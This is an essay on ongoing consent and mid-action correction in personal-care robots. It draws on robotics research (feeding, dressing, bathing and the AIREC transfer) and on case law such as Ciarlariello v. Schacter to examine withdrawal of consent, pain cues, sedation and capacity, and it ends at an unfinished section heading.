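# Ongoing Consent and Mid-Action Correction in AI Systems That Provide Personal Care

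## Personal care by robots and the ways it can be interrupted

Personal care is hands-on help with bodily needs such as eating, washing, dressing, using the toilet and getting from bed to chair. Relatives, nurses and paid carers do nearly all of it. Robots have started to do small parts of it, mostly in laboratories, and a few homes already have machines that remind a person to wash or eat. A person may agree to any of these tasks and feel differently a minute later. Ongoing consent means permission that must hold throughout an action.

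Suppose a robot arm is washing a woman's forearm with a damp cloth. She agreed to the wash, but now she says, "That's sore." She may want the robot to stop or to press less hard. Or she may only be mentioning that the cloth crossed a bruise, and still want to be washed.

If she wants the washing to end, her words are a withdrawal of permission for an action that has already begun. The robot must then take the cloth away and keep it away until she agrees again. In ordinary care, her decision has legal force. A discomfort signal is a word, a movement such as a flinch, an expression or a measured force suggesting that the action hurts or distresses the person, whether or not they want it to end. The robot should reduce the pressure immediately, then find out what she wants. A correction is an instruction, in words or by touch, to continue the action differently. If her words are a correction,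 the robot should keep washing, but more lightly.

A robot that mistakes a withdrawal of consent for a correction keeps washing someone who has refused. The opposite mistake leaves the person wet and half washed, and after a few such episodes she may stop mentioning that anything hurts. If the robot is washing her forearm, it can lift the cloth and ask whether to go on, which is harmless whatever she meant. A robot holding her above the floor can't let go and ask. Its safe state, the posture, grip and force at which it can stay without harming her, depends on how far the action has gone. Halfway through a lift, reaching that state may mean lowering her onto the bed behind her or the chair in front.

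### What systems do as of late 2026

Feeding robots have moved furthest into everyday use. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes one system that its developers took into homes, offices and cafeterias, and another, FEAST, that two community researchers used at home for five days. FEAST's designers first studied the needs of 21 people with disabilities. Users state their preferences in speech or text, and a language model turns these into changes to the robot's sequence of steps. Diners can adjust the meal this way, but stopping a fork on its way to the mouth is a separate and more urgent problem. Cost, complexity and limited adaptability still restrict the use of feeding robots.

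Robot-assisted dressing is still confined to the laboratory, and most systems require the person to keep the arm still. *Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to allow movement, since people shift their arms from fatigue or discomfort. Nine volunteers sat beside a robot arm that pulled a vest, a shirt or a windbreaker over one of their arms. They held still until the sleeve was on and then moved in set ways, such as waving or using a phone. A camera tracked the uncovered part of the arm, and the robot adjusted its path to follow. The method's success rate was 89%.

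This is real progress for comfort, but the robot can miss a sign that the person wants it to stop. It follows the arm and keeps dressing whether the person moves because the sleeve hurts or to pick up a phone. None of the six test movements represented a wish to stop. The team did set a safety threshold of 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms, on the force at the robot's tool, but this would be more likely to prevent injury than soreness.

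Research on bathing is at an earlier stage. For *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026), Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues recorded three clinicians in pressure-sensing gloves as they washed six able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31. A robot arm with a soft hand then repeated the strokes on a mannequin. When it simply replayed them, the hand often lost contact or pressed too hard, so the researchers put a sensing glove on the robot too. The hand then moved towards the body until the total pressure matched the recording, and backed away when the pressure was too high. The target is therefore the pressure a clinician judged right for somebody else, and the woman with the sore forearm would need some other way to lower it. The researchers write that current systems lack the safety and reliability for sustained contact of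 this kind.

*Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that 66.7% of residential facilities in Japan use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a transfer aid, although transfer aids attract the larger subsidy. Some Japanese developers build robots for tasks that don't involve touching residents. In *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*, the Korean reporter 서 (2026) describes watching a robot handle laundry, a job its makers chose because care staff need not do it themselves. In China, by contrast, a Shenzhen company offers humanoid care robots for toileting, bathing, feeding, dressing and transfers, and care homes and community centres are piloting similar products, according to *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) from the news portal 凤凰网.

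Robots in private homes mostly provide care by talking. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a visit to Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia. A wheeled robot called Stretch 4, which a university laboratory runs for the family, rolls out several times a day. It asks him to answer yes or no to exercising, and plays a workout video if he agrees. It also reminds him about meals and medicine, and prompts him to wash once he is in the bathroom. His wife can now leave him at home while she shops.

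Software like this cannot hurt anyone's arm, but it also carries out actions that a person may want to stop partway. Agreeing to start a workout does not mean agreeing to continue through the tenth minute. The user can walk away from a screen, so the risk is being pressured by repeated prompts. People are fairly relaxed about this. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a summary of research on values in human-robot interaction, reports that people accept repeated medication reminders, while some worry about robots becoming "bossy" and older adults insist on the right to decline exercise.

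### The AIREC transfer

Lifting is the hardest of these tasks, and its most advanced demonstration dates from November 2026. AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), a wheeled humanoid, lifted a medical mannequin off a hospital bed, turned, and set it down in a wheelchair without anyone intervening. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Into My Arms* that they believe this is the first such transfer by a humanoid. Japanese robots moved real people from bed to chair between 2006 and 2015, but a carer did part of the work, such as lifting the legs.

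The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall and weighed 15 kilograms, about as much as a small child. The team loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task. They had trained the robot's policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movements, by trial and error in simulation, where it received the body's position at every step and could adjust. On the physical robot, the researchers replayed movements recorded in simulation. The replay ran at a third of the original speed and was "open-loop", which means that nothing about the mannequin's position or reaction changed what came next. The same replay sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. If a person in the robot's arms had asked to go back to bed, the request could not have changed the robot's movements.

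According to Miller and colleagues, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50-kilogram person half a metre out, but the motors are rated for 220. Stronger motors exist, so they regard safety as the deeper problem. With a neural network of this type, there is no guarantee that a small change in the situation will not cause a dangerous movement. They call touch sensing over the whole body imperative and recommend force-limited control in the meantime.

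To prepare the policy for spasms and tremors, the researchers applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest. The policy learned to hold the body tighter and closer. This is sensible for a spasm, but a person struggling to get free also pushes. The training included nothing to distinguish the two cases, so a robot that behaved this way with a real patient might respond to a refusal by gripping harder.

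### From sensor to motor

Most care robots that react to their surroundings run a loop. Cameras, microphones, force sensors and joint sensors take measurements, and the policy turns these into a movement command. A motor controller, which runs much faster than the policy, turns the command into torque at each joint, and the sensors measure again.

In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. In the usual design, according to *VLALagBench* (2026), a vision-language model interprets the images and words, and a second network, the action expert, generates the motion. Because large networks are slow, they usually output an action chunk instead of a single movement. An action chunk is a short series of movements that the robot may carry out before the policy takes in new input.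 In the basic loop described in *rMuscle* (2026), the robot finishes the whole chunk before the next observation. Other designs discard part of the chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench*, the policy predicts ten steps, and the robot performs five before a new chunk replaces the rest.

Chunks in real systems can be longer. The widely used model π0 learns to predict 50 steps and carries out 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). At 25 steps a second, 25 steps take one second, during which the robot may not respond to a cry of pain. *FutureRTC* (2026) notes that shorter chunks often make the motion jerky where one chunk meets the next, which is unpleasant when a robot's hand is touching skin.

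The controller decides how hard the arm insists on its commanded position. In the simple form that Miller and colleagues used in simulation, the torque at a joint is

τ = K_p(θ_cmd − θ) − K_d·θ̇

where θ_cmd is the commanded angle, θ the measured angle and θ̇ the speed of the joint. K_p sets the stiffness and K_d the damping. With a high K_p the arm resists any push. Compliant control makes the arm yield, like a soft spring, when something presses on it. The dressing experiments in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) used a common type, impedance control, to protect participants who were making large arm movements. Yielding is still some way from stopping. The commanded position stays where it was, and when the person's strength gives out the arm drifts back towards it.

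An emergency stop works outside the loop, halting the robot whatever the policy has commanded, usually by cutting motor power or braking the joints. AIREC has one that triggers automatically when the robot's balance point leaves a square with 12-centimetre sides. Other safety stops trigger when a joint exceeds its limits for torque or position error. These often triggered while the robot was lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, and the team could not fix the problem. If the robot had been lowering a patient, it would have stopped just above the seat with her weight in its arms, for reasons unrelated to anything she did.

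A person can signal the robot at several points in this chain. The first is before the action starts, when the robot asks a question, as with the New Hampshire robot. During the action, the person's words can reach the policy as a new instruction, but it takes effect at the next chunk at the earliest, and a VLA may not stop even then. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, recommends a layered design where users need to make live corrections. In this design, an upper model handles language and sets subtasks for a lower model that moves the arm.

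A person's touch or movement can change the robot's actions at a lower level of control. Sun and colleagues' dressing robot adjusts each chunk of movement while carrying it out, using the latest view of the person's arm. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) tested a robot arm covered in artificial skin that draws back when someone presses it ("withdrawal" here refers to the arm's movement, not to consent). The last option is the emergency stop button, which only works for people who can reach it.

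When a signal enters a robot's control system at a lower level, the robot responds faster but loses more of the signal's meaning. A pressure reflex would take the cloth off a person's sore forearm almost at once, but it cannot distinguish "stop" from "more gently". A language model might distinguish them a second or two later. A washing robot therefore needs both, so that the reflex can remove the cloth while the language model works out what the person meant.

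### Who is present, and why care differs from factory work

The person receiving care may be alone with the robot, or a carer may be in the room. A carer can notice a wince and press a button that the person cannot reach, but may also be in a hurry to finish the wash. A third party may be watching from elsewhere. The company 1X says its staff can remotely guide its household robot, NEO, at scheduled times, through tasks it cannot yet do alone. 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher. If operators ever guide body care this way, they will depend on cameras and microphones for signs that a carer at the bedside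 could also feel by hand.

Factory safety relies largely on keeping people away from moving robots or limiting the force of collisions. Personal care requires contact, so a rule to stop on contact would end every wash at the first touch. A factory worker who dislikes what a robot is doing can usually step back, but a person receiving care may be lying down, weak or paralysed, with one arm in a sleeve. HRI Value Compass holds that a robot should never physically constrain its user, but an arm that freezes while gripping that sleeve would do that. When the robot stops, it therefore also has to release its grip if that is safe.

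Some proposals make the person's ability to signal consent a condition of using a robot. *CRAB-H* (2026), a scheme for certifying healthcare robots task by task, outlines a profile for wheelchair transfers that requires continuous supervision and covers patients of 40 to 120 kilograms who can signal consent. AIREC, which has a maximum payload of about 35 kilograms, could not lift the lightest of these patients. The profile excludes people with advanced dementia or severe brain injury who cannot signal consent, many of whom need lifting every day.

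## Consent during an action and its withdrawal

A certification scheme can require that patients be able to signal consent, but a patient's consent before a lift does not settle what the robot may do halfway through. The argument for ongoing consent is that touching a person's body requires their permission, which they can withdraw at any time. An action that began with consent is therefore no longer permitted once consent ends, even if only a minute of work remains.

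The argument also depends on the rarely stated premise that consent covers an action moment by moment. If consent instead lasted until the action ended, a woman could refuse tomorrow's wash but could not stop today's once it had started. Doctors in a Canadian case argued something like this, and the country's highest court rejected it.

### Testing the premises

The legal requirement for permission to touch someone is well established. Bélanger-Hardy (1993), in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination*, explains that a health professional who touches a patient technically commits battery, the civil wrong of unlawful touching, and that the patient's consent is the defence. Good intentions do not replace consent. CMPA's *Consent* (2006), a guide for Canadian doctors, lists cases of battery in which the treatment made medical sense. One doctor put an anaesthetic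 into a patient's left arm after the patient had forbidden it. Another had consent to operate on a toe but operated on the patient's back. Consent covers only what the person agreed to, so a robot with consent to wash a forearm does not have consent to wash a chest.

The permission need not be spoken. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) use tort law to distinguish kinds of consent for robot designers, including express consent, which a person gives in words, and inferred consent, which others read from conduct. A diner who pushes a plate away may be letting the waiter take it. Similarly, someone who holds out an arm to a washing robot has usually agreed to the wash.

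There are exceptions to the need for consent. Sarathy and colleagues describe "presumed consent", where a person has not agreed but would if there were a chance to ask. It covers pushing a child out of the way of a car and tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Doctors may treat a patient who cannot consent in an emergency, but the CMPA limits this to severe suffering or an imminent threat to life or health, and rules out convenience as a reason. If a person faints during a transfer, the robot may lower her without waiting for an answer. A routine wash of someone who is awake fits none of these exceptions, because the robot can ask her.

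The claim that people can end permission at any time is more open to challenge, since many agreements are binding. A customer who orders a made-to-measure coat may have to pay for it even if she changes her mind. But Sarathy and colleagues explain that a contract depends on what the parties outwardly did, whereas consent to touch is a state of mind, the person's actual willingness. Someone who is no longer willing therefore no longer consents, even if she agreed ten minutes earlier.

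Willingness can end without any outward sign. Sarathy and colleagues use the term "apparent consent" for cases where a carer reasonably but wrongly believes that the person still agrees. Apparent consent may excuse the carer, but on their account the touch is still wrong. A carer who takes this seriously will look for signs of a change of mind and not just wait for an objection.

More simply, the ticket view fails because people get to decide what happens to their own bodies, and that applies to a touch in the fifth minute as much as to the first. If one yes covered the whole task, the carer would control the person's body until the task ended.

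The ticket view is partly right, though. Some actions only make sense when complete, and a person left halfway between bed and chair is worse off than in either. Stopping also requires more touching, because someone has to lower her. So when she withdraws consent, the robot loses permission to continue the task, but it may still do what is needed to end the contact without hurting her.

### Ciarlariello v. Schacter

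In the Canadian case, which Bélanger-Hardy describes in detail, a patient objected in the middle of a procedure. Giovanna Ciarlariello, aged 49, developed a violent headache on 20 December 1980 while working at Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto. Doctors there diagnosed bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. They needed an angiogram to locate the aneurysm. A doctor passes a thin tube called a catheter from the groin towards the arteries of the head and neck, then injects a substance that makes the arteries visible on an X-ray. The procedure carried small risks of paralysis and death.

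Ciarlariello spoke mostly Italian and was drowsy from sedatives when she signed the consent form for her first angiogram. The radiologist, Dr Keller, doubted that she had understood it, destroyed the form and sent her back to Mount Sinai so that staff could consult her family. Her daughter then signed in her presence. The test went smoothly but did not clearly show an aneurysm, so her doctors arranged another.

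A colleague, Dr Greco, began the second angiogram on 29 December. He examined two arteries without trouble. At the third, Ciarlariello began to moan, cry out and hyperventilate, and she drew up her legs. Greco secured the catheter so that it could not break inside her, and Keller came in from the next room. The hyperventilation had made Ciarlariello's fingers rigid. When she got her breath back, she told the doctors that she had had enough and to stop the test.

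They stopped and pulled the catheter partly back, leaving it in Ciarlariello's body. Keller calmed her and tested her movement and sensation. Her right hand was numb and she could not move it at first, but within minutes only some weakness remained. After about ten minutes, Keller asked about continuing, saying that one artery was left and it would take five minutes. Ciarlariello told her to go ahead. The last injection caused an extremely rare reaction that left Ciarlariello almost completely paralysed.

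She and her family sued, and her estate carried on the case after she died. They lost in all three courts, but the courts disagreed about why. The trial judge found that she had suspended her consent and then "freely reactivated" it. The Court of Appeal thought the decision to finish was for the doctors, and that "legal precision must give way to medical judgment". According to its docket, the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the family's appeal on 22 April 1993. The court was unanimous, and it called the appeal court's reasoning a serious mistake. If medical judgment decided the matter, doctors could override a patient's express objection whenever they thought it best to carry on.

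The judges held that the right to decide which procedures to undergo includes the right to stop one that is under way. Once a patient indicates that she wants to stop, the doctor must comply. The only exception is when medical evidence shows that stopping would endanger her life or cause immediate and serious problems for her health. Bélanger-Hardy argues that this exception should be read narrowly, allowing a doctor to close an open wound or take out a catheter, but not to finish the treatment against the patient's will. The conduct of Ciarlariello's doctors fits this reading. Greco did not need permission to keep the catheter from breaking, but Keller asked for Ciarlariello's permission before the final injection.

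The court also required a doctor to obtain fresh informed consent before starting again. It rejected Keller and Greco's argument that consent lasts for the whole treatment and that going through the risks again could harm a patient who was already frightened. The doctor need not repeat every risk, but must answer the patient's concerns and tell her about any change that could affect her decision to go on, such as a change in the risks or the procedure becoming less necessary. In this case, the medical witnesses persuaded the courts that nothing relevant had changed.

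A washing robot could meet this standard quite easily. If the cloth crosses an old bruise and the woman tells the robot to stop, the robot may only need to ask whether she wants to go on with lighter pressure. If her skin has broken or a force sensor has failed, the robot needs to tell her before she answers.

Bélanger-Hardy accepts the result but doubts that Ciarlariello's second consent was free. She was seriously ill and lying on an examination table with a tube in her groin, ten minutes after a panic so severe that her hands had seized up. Around her stood busy doctors who wanted to finish. The Supreme Court did not examine this pressure, probably because the family's lawyers had raised it only indirectly. Even the trial judge, who found for the doctors, remarked that the operating table is a poor place to ask for consent.

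Bélanger-Hardy also usefully distinguishes asking permission to continue, as Keller did, from offering a choice between continuing and stopping. Ideally, she writes, the doctors would have left the room for a few minutes and let the daughter or a social worker explain the choice. She concedes that this may seem idealistic and expensive.

A robot can wait more easily than a human carer, unless it has been scheduled to see other patients. But the person may still feel pressed to say yes if she is cold, wet and half undressed. The robot should therefore dry and cover her, if she accepts that, before asking whether to continue. It should also offer stopping as a real option, for example by asking "Shall I finish the other arm, or leave it there?"

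### When a carer may delay stopping

Professional guidance mostly agrees with the Canadian court, but its wording varies in ways that matter for a machine. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* advises doctors to stop "as soon as it is safe to do so" and then explain the consequences of leaving the procedure unfinished, without appearing to coerce the patient. Doctors should also tell patients that stopping will not compromise their care. In the guidance's example, a man having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, insists that the surgeon stop just after the surgeon has seen a suspicious growth. The surgeon stops and explains the situation, and the man agrees to more sedation so that the examination can continue.

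Under English guidance from 2009, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, the practitioner should first stop if at all possible, then find out what is wrong and explain the consequences of not finishing. Continuing without consent may be lawful if stopping would genuinely put the person's life at risk, but only until that risk has passed.

A Massachusetts appeals court used a third test in 2020. The family of Donna Zaleskas, who had terminal cancer, alleged that X-ray technologists at a Boston hospital continued an examination after she asked them to stop. A lower court ruled for the hospital, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals can be sued for battery when patients say 'stop'* and Radiology Business' *Saying 'stop' during imaging enough to withdraw consent, sue provider for battery* report that the appeals court let the claim proceed. The court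 held that continuing may be battery if the patient unambiguously withdraws consent and stopping is "medically feasible". Worcester Medicine (2020) adds that the family would not need an expert to show that she had withdrawn consent, but might need one to show that stopping was feasible.

These tests lead to the same result for most personal care, because a robot can always stop washing an arm or brushing hair. They lead to different results during a lift. Stopping with a patient in mid-air might not endanger her life, so a robot that followed the English wording literally would leave her hanging there. "As soon as it is safe" works better because it lets the robot lower her first.

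The word "safe" can also be read too broadly. A care home might think it unsafe to leave a resident unwashed because her skin could become sore. That may be a good reason to persuade her, or to come back in an hour, but it doesn't justify continuing to wash her now. A rule for robots should allow a delay in stopping only when stopping at that point in the movement would hurt the person. The harm of leaving the task undone shouldn't count, except in the rare emergencies that the courts allow for.

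### What happens in practice

Ciarlariello's doctors stopped when she told them to, but other patients report that stopping a procedure was much harder. Cromme, Harrison and Finlay (2026), in *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women’s accounts of hysteroscopy*, studied what women wrote about hysteroscopy, an examination of the inside of the womb with a small camera. In the United Kingdom, most patients have it as outpatients, while awake. Earlier studies found that more than 85% of patients felt pain and between 15% and 34.8% felt severe pain.

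The researchers collected 4,769 posts from Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, from March 2018 to the end of 2024. They removed second-hand accounts and off-topic posts, which left 4,644 posts in 261 discussions. They read the posts repeatedly, labelled what they found and grouped the labels into five themes, one of which they called "contingent consent". The women had agreed on the understanding that the information they received was accurate and that they could withdraw, and often neither turned out to be true.

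Some women had heard that the procedure would feel like a smear test. One fainted afterwards. Others knew that they could ask the doctor to stop but felt unable to. One wrote that stopping halfway is "made to sound easy", but that few women would do it in a room full of people who are on a tight schedule and want to finish. Another described "implicit (and in my case explicit) pressure just to plough on". A woman who feared she had cancer put up with the pain because the alternative was to wait months for a general anaesthetic. At least one woman wrote that she had begged the doctor to stop, and that he blamed her pain on her earlier caesarean sections.

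These accounts cannot show how often this happens, because people with bad experiences are more likely to post about them. Cromme and colleagues cite evidence that about 70% to 80% of women tolerate the procedure in some settings. The study also includes only the patients' side. It is still good evidence of how someone can keep a formal right to stop but be unable to use it. The obstacles were often ordinary, such as embarrassment, a tight schedule and the prospect of a long wait for anything better.

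A robot could remove some of these obstacles, because nobody needs to worry about wasting its time or hurting its feelings. But stopping still has a downside if the next wash is three days away, or if the only alternative is a carer who comes once a week. Whoever runs the service can reduce that downside by letting people resume the same afternoon.

One woman made it clear that she was in a lot of pain, but later found that her notes said she had "tolerated the procedure well". A robot's log could mislead in the same way if it records only that a wash began with consent and ended on time, because the entry would be the same whether the person was content or had given up objecting.

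### Cries of pain

Even a carer who is determined to respect withdrawal of consent will sometimes be unsure whether a person with capacity has withdrawn it. Having capacity means being able to understand and weigh the decision. The law and the signals of withdrawal are different for people who lack capacity.

Suppose the woman with the sore forearm cries out. The 2009 English guidance warns that what seems to be an objection may be a cry of pain, and that the practitioner may be able to reassure the person and continue with their consent. According to Worcester Medicine, the Massachusetts court likewise said that complaints of pain and discomfort are not enough to withdraw consent. This is reasonable because people choose plenty of things that hurt, such as having tangled hair combed out or a stiff shoulder eased into a sleeve. If the carer stops at every wince, the care takes longer and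 the person doesn't get what she asked for.

However, nobody can tell what a cry means from the cry alone, and the carer who interprets it may want to finish. Women in the hysteroscopy study described doctors who insisted that the procedure could not hurt that much. The case for pausing is therefore strong when a pause does little harm, as when washing someone with a washcloth.

The legal sources conflict with this less than they first appear to. The English guidance recommends stopping and then finding out what the person meant. The Massachusetts ruling concerns when a patient can sue for battery. A court has reason to want a clear refusal before it holds a technologist liable, but a robot needs much less to justify asking a question.

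### Speech under sedation

A sedated person may clearly say "stop" but be unable to make decisions. In the English case of *Connolly*, a woman said that she had withdrawn her consent during an angiogram. 39 Essex Chambers reports that the judge was not satisfied that she had done so, or that she had the capacity to, because staff had given her painkillers and sedatives. By then the doctors had found a life-threatening blockage, and the judge accepted that stopping would have killed her. The emergency alone would have justified continuing, so the case is weak support for ignoring sedated patients' requests to stop in general.

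A South Carolina case involved no emergency. Nitus Joanne Linog, who was terrified of dentists, was sedated for an elective gum treatment. Her lawyers, Fudenberg and Waggoner, argue in *Final Brief of Appellant* that she tried to leave the chair and said "Stop" and "Let me out of here", mixed with speech that made no sense. The anaesthetist deepened the sedation, and someone tied her arms to the chair. The dentist kept working for three and a half hours and gave up with about a quarter of the treatment done. This is her side's account, although it draws heavily on the defendants' testimony. The trial court ruled against her because she had no expert witness.

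The case for continuing is that she made her decision with a clear head, wanted the treatment, and took sedation because she knew that fear would get in the way. Words she could not remember afterwards might be weak evidence of what she wanted. But she had not agreed to restraints, nor told anyone to ignore her protests. Postponing the treatment would have been a very small burden compared with three and a half hours tied to a chair.

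The anaesthetist's own expert suggested a simple rule: a medicated patient can withdraw consent but cannot give it. This asymmetry is justified because a person can have the treatment later if the carer wrongly stops, but nobody can undo touching that she did not want. Canadian cases support the second half of the rule. Bélanger-Hardy describes a young woman who had clearly refused an epidural, an anaesthetic injection in the back. Half an hour before surgery, when she was already medicated, the anaesthetist pressed her until she gave in. The court held her consent invalid. In another case, the judge said that the doctor must prove that sedation probably had not affected the patient's understanding.

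Canadian law does not go quite as far as the expert did. In *Ciarlariello*, the court found no evidence that medication had prevented the patient from agreeing to continue, so a sedated patient's consent can be valid. The court left a sedated patient's capacity to withdraw consent to be decided on the facts. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if there is the slightest doubt. Medical Protection asks doctors to respect requests to stop even from patients who lack capacity, if they are in pain or discomfort.

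At home, the same problem will arise with someone who is drowsy from a sleeping tablet or strong painkillers. The robot should stop when she mumbles "stop", but it should not treat a mumbled "all right" as permission to start again. It can wait until she is properly awake. If it cannot leave her as she is, it should call someone.

### Instructions to keep going

Some people will want to tell the robot in advance not to stop. A man with a stiff shoulder may say, "I always complain when you do this arm. Keep going." He has the capacity to consent, he knows what dressing feels like, and nervous carers have left him half dressed too often. Ignoring his instruction would treat him as if he did not know what he wanted, and would make the robot useless to him.

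But his instruction is itself a form of consent, which he can withdraw. He still has capacity when he shouts "stop" in the middle of dressing, and there is no obvious reason why what he said at breakfast should override what he says now, in pain. He also cannot have foreseen everything. A complaint that usually means a stiff joint could today mean that his thumb has caught in the cuff.

The CMPA guide explains that, under Canadian law on assisted dying, an eligible patient who expects to lose capacity can sometimes waive final consent in writing. The waiver becomes invalid if the person then refuses or resists through words, sounds or gestures. Present resistance therefore overrides an advance instruction, even when the person may not understand what is happening. The comparison with dressing is imperfect, because the waiver is meant for someone who can no longer decide and the stakes are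 far higher. But the man with the stiff shoulder does understand what is happening, so his present refusal should carry at least as much weight.

A workable answer is to let the instruction change how the robot interprets his complaints while he keeps his right to stop. The robot may treat groans and "ow" during that one movement as expected, but one agreed signal always ends it. If he swears and says "stop" without meaning it, he can choose a different word as the signal. The instruction should cover a particular task and expire after a while. It has to come from him, and a carer who is behind schedule must not be able to set it.

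He may also ask for an instruction that he cannot later revoke. The case for allowing it is that adults may make binding commitments in other parts of life, and he is the one who bears the pain. But a robot that obeyed would keep forcing his arm into a sleeve while he told it to stop, and it would have no way to detect the day he meant it. Because so little is at stake in getting dressed, the case against allowing it seems clearly stronger.

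### Silence

People receiving care say nothing most of the time, and their silence usually means that all is well. A robot that asked "Is this all right?" with every stroke of the cloth would be unbearable. Sarathy and colleagues likewise say that robots for older people would be a burden if they sought approval for every motor movement.

Silence can also hide reluctance. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a taxi driver who takes an unusual route through an area the passenger associates with a past trauma. The passenger says nothing, so the driver could probably claim apparent consent if the passenger later sued. They think the driver should still notice if the passenger looks away from the window or closes their eyes, and should consider another route. The women who stayed quiet during hysteroscopy were in a similar position, but they were in more pain and had less chance of getting out.

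A care robot can reasonably treat silence as continuing a permission that the person actually gave, but not as granting a new one. If a woman has let it wash her arm, it can go on washing while she is quiet, provided nothing else suggests distress. It should ask before it moves to another part of her body. The CMPA similarly advises doctors that, even where a patient's behaviour implies consent to an examination, it may be wise to tell the patient before examining the breasts, genitals or rectum.

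If the robot asks a direct question and the person doesn't answer, it should pause where it safely can. The person may not have heard, or may have fallen asleep or become unwell, so the robot shouldn't take the silence as consent.

### How robotics has taken up consent

Sarathy and colleagues argued in 2019 that research on human-robot interaction had focused on what people prefer, such as the direction from which a robot approaches them, and had neglected what they permit. A person who generally dislikes robots coming from behind may still be glad if one pushes her out of the path of a car, so knowing her preferences is not enough to know what she would consent to.

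Their most useful contribution to personal care is a list of cues. A person can grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now, attach a condition to it or revoke it. The same word can have different meanings. A diner who says "no" when a waiter offers more wine denies consent, but if she has already agreed and the waiter is pouring, "no" revokes it. To tell these apart, a robot must remember what it currently has permission to do. It must also work out what the word refers to, since "no" during a wash could be an answer to the robot's question, an objection to the water temperature or a request to stop the wash.

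They also propose that robot designers include a mechanism to interrupt or suppress even automatic behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or moving the eyes, when consent changes. AIREC's trained response to a push, which is to tighten its hold, would need such a mechanism.

The paper suggests using explicit rules to connect cues with behaviour, because statistical language systems might not represent how context changes what an utterance does. This concern is weaker now, since language models handle indirect speech far better than the systems of 2019 did. An explicit record of permissions is still useful, because a vision-language-action (VLA) model can work without keeping any list of what the person has allowed, so a carer may have nothing to check and the person may have nothing to cancel. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open how sure a robot must be about a cue before it acts.

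Designers also need to separate permission to touch from permission to use data. A bathing robot's cameras record an undressed person, who may well have to accept privacy terms before she can use the robot. Those terms can cover the recording, but they don't permit the robot to touch her. If she withdraws consent to touch, the robot has to act at once, whereas if she withdraws consent to the recording, the company can stop collecting images and delete the old ones.

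A person's privacy can conflict with her ability to withdraw consent. Suppose a woman agrees to let a robot wash her but switches off its camera because she does not want anyone to see her. The robot may then be unable to see her wave it away. It should tell her this before it starts, and it should not wash her unless she has another way to stop it.

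## Refusal by people who cannot reliably say stop

Many of the people who need the most washing, feeding and lifting cannot reliably explain whether they want it to stop, because of dementia, a brain injury or severe illness. If a person with capacity cries out during a wash, she can explain a moment later whether she wants it to end. People with these conditions may not follow the question, or may lose track of it before they answer, but they can still pull an arm away.

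### Capacity, assent and dissent

In England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the information relevant to a decision, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents this. NICE, which writes guidance for health and social care in England, stresses that the test applies to one specific decision at the time it has to be made. A woman who cannot decide whether to sell her house may still be able to decide whether to have her hair washed this morning. Carers must presume that she can until an assessment shows otherwise.

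A diagnosis, a person's behaviour or a choice that others think unwise is not enough to show that the person lacks capacity. If a robot's software treated resistance as a sign of confusion, and confusion as a reason to carry on, it would be making the inference that the guidance rules out.

Some people who cannot speak have the capacity to make decisions. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* (Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) describes filming ten patients on ventilators in intensive care. The patients waved, grimaced, clicked their tongues, banged on the bed and breathed hard enough to set off the ventilator's alarm. If staff were slow to respond, the patients had to signal harder. The researchers counted 142 small bedside decisions, and in more than half, staff went ahead without asking what the patient preferred.

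People who may lack the legal capacity to consent to care can still assent, by going along with it, or dissent, by objecting to it. In June 2026 assent gained legal weight in the United Kingdom, but only on the question of confinement. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), people who lack capacity to decide on their living arrangements may still give or withhold "valid consent" to their confinement. They must have a basic awareness of the arrangements and be able to show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt.

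Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". They had argued that a lack of objection should not count, because the wishes of people without capacity are often too hard to read. The judges replied, in a passage quoted in the University of Exeter's *Dignity & Democracy*, that difficulty in reading some people's wishes is no reason to ignore everyone's. Both sides have a point, because ignoring assent means treating contented people as detained, while relying on it gives the care system an incentive to find it. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent, since people may stay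 silent because they are sedated, fear the consequences or don't want to be a burden.

The ruling does not treat calm behaviour as permission for each wash. A robot can take assent as a sign that care is going well, and it has reason to stop and find out why if the person dissents.

### What resistance means

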